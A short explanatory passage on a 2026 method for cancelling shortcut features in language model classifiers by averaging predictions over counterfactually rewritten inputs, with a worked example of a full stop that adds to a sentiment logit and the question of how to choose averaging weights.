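Averaging a single model's predictions can also cancel the effect of a shortcut. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to write versions of an input in which the shortcut has a different value, then takes a weighted average of the language model's predictions. The method doesn't require retraining or access to the model's weights.

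For the classifier that adds 2.4 for a full stop, one would average its logits for each review with and without the full stop. Every review then gets 1.2 from this source, so the full stop no longer distinguishes one review from another. The added 1.2 still pushes every review towards "positive", which suggests why the choice of weights matters. Matton and colleagues prove that the best predictor unaffected by the shortcut is such a weighted average, but also that the right weights depend on the training data and generally can't be worked out from the model and unlabelled test examples. Their practical version therefore chooses among several weighting schemes. It beat other methods that work at test time and came close to models fine-tuned on data without the correlation.
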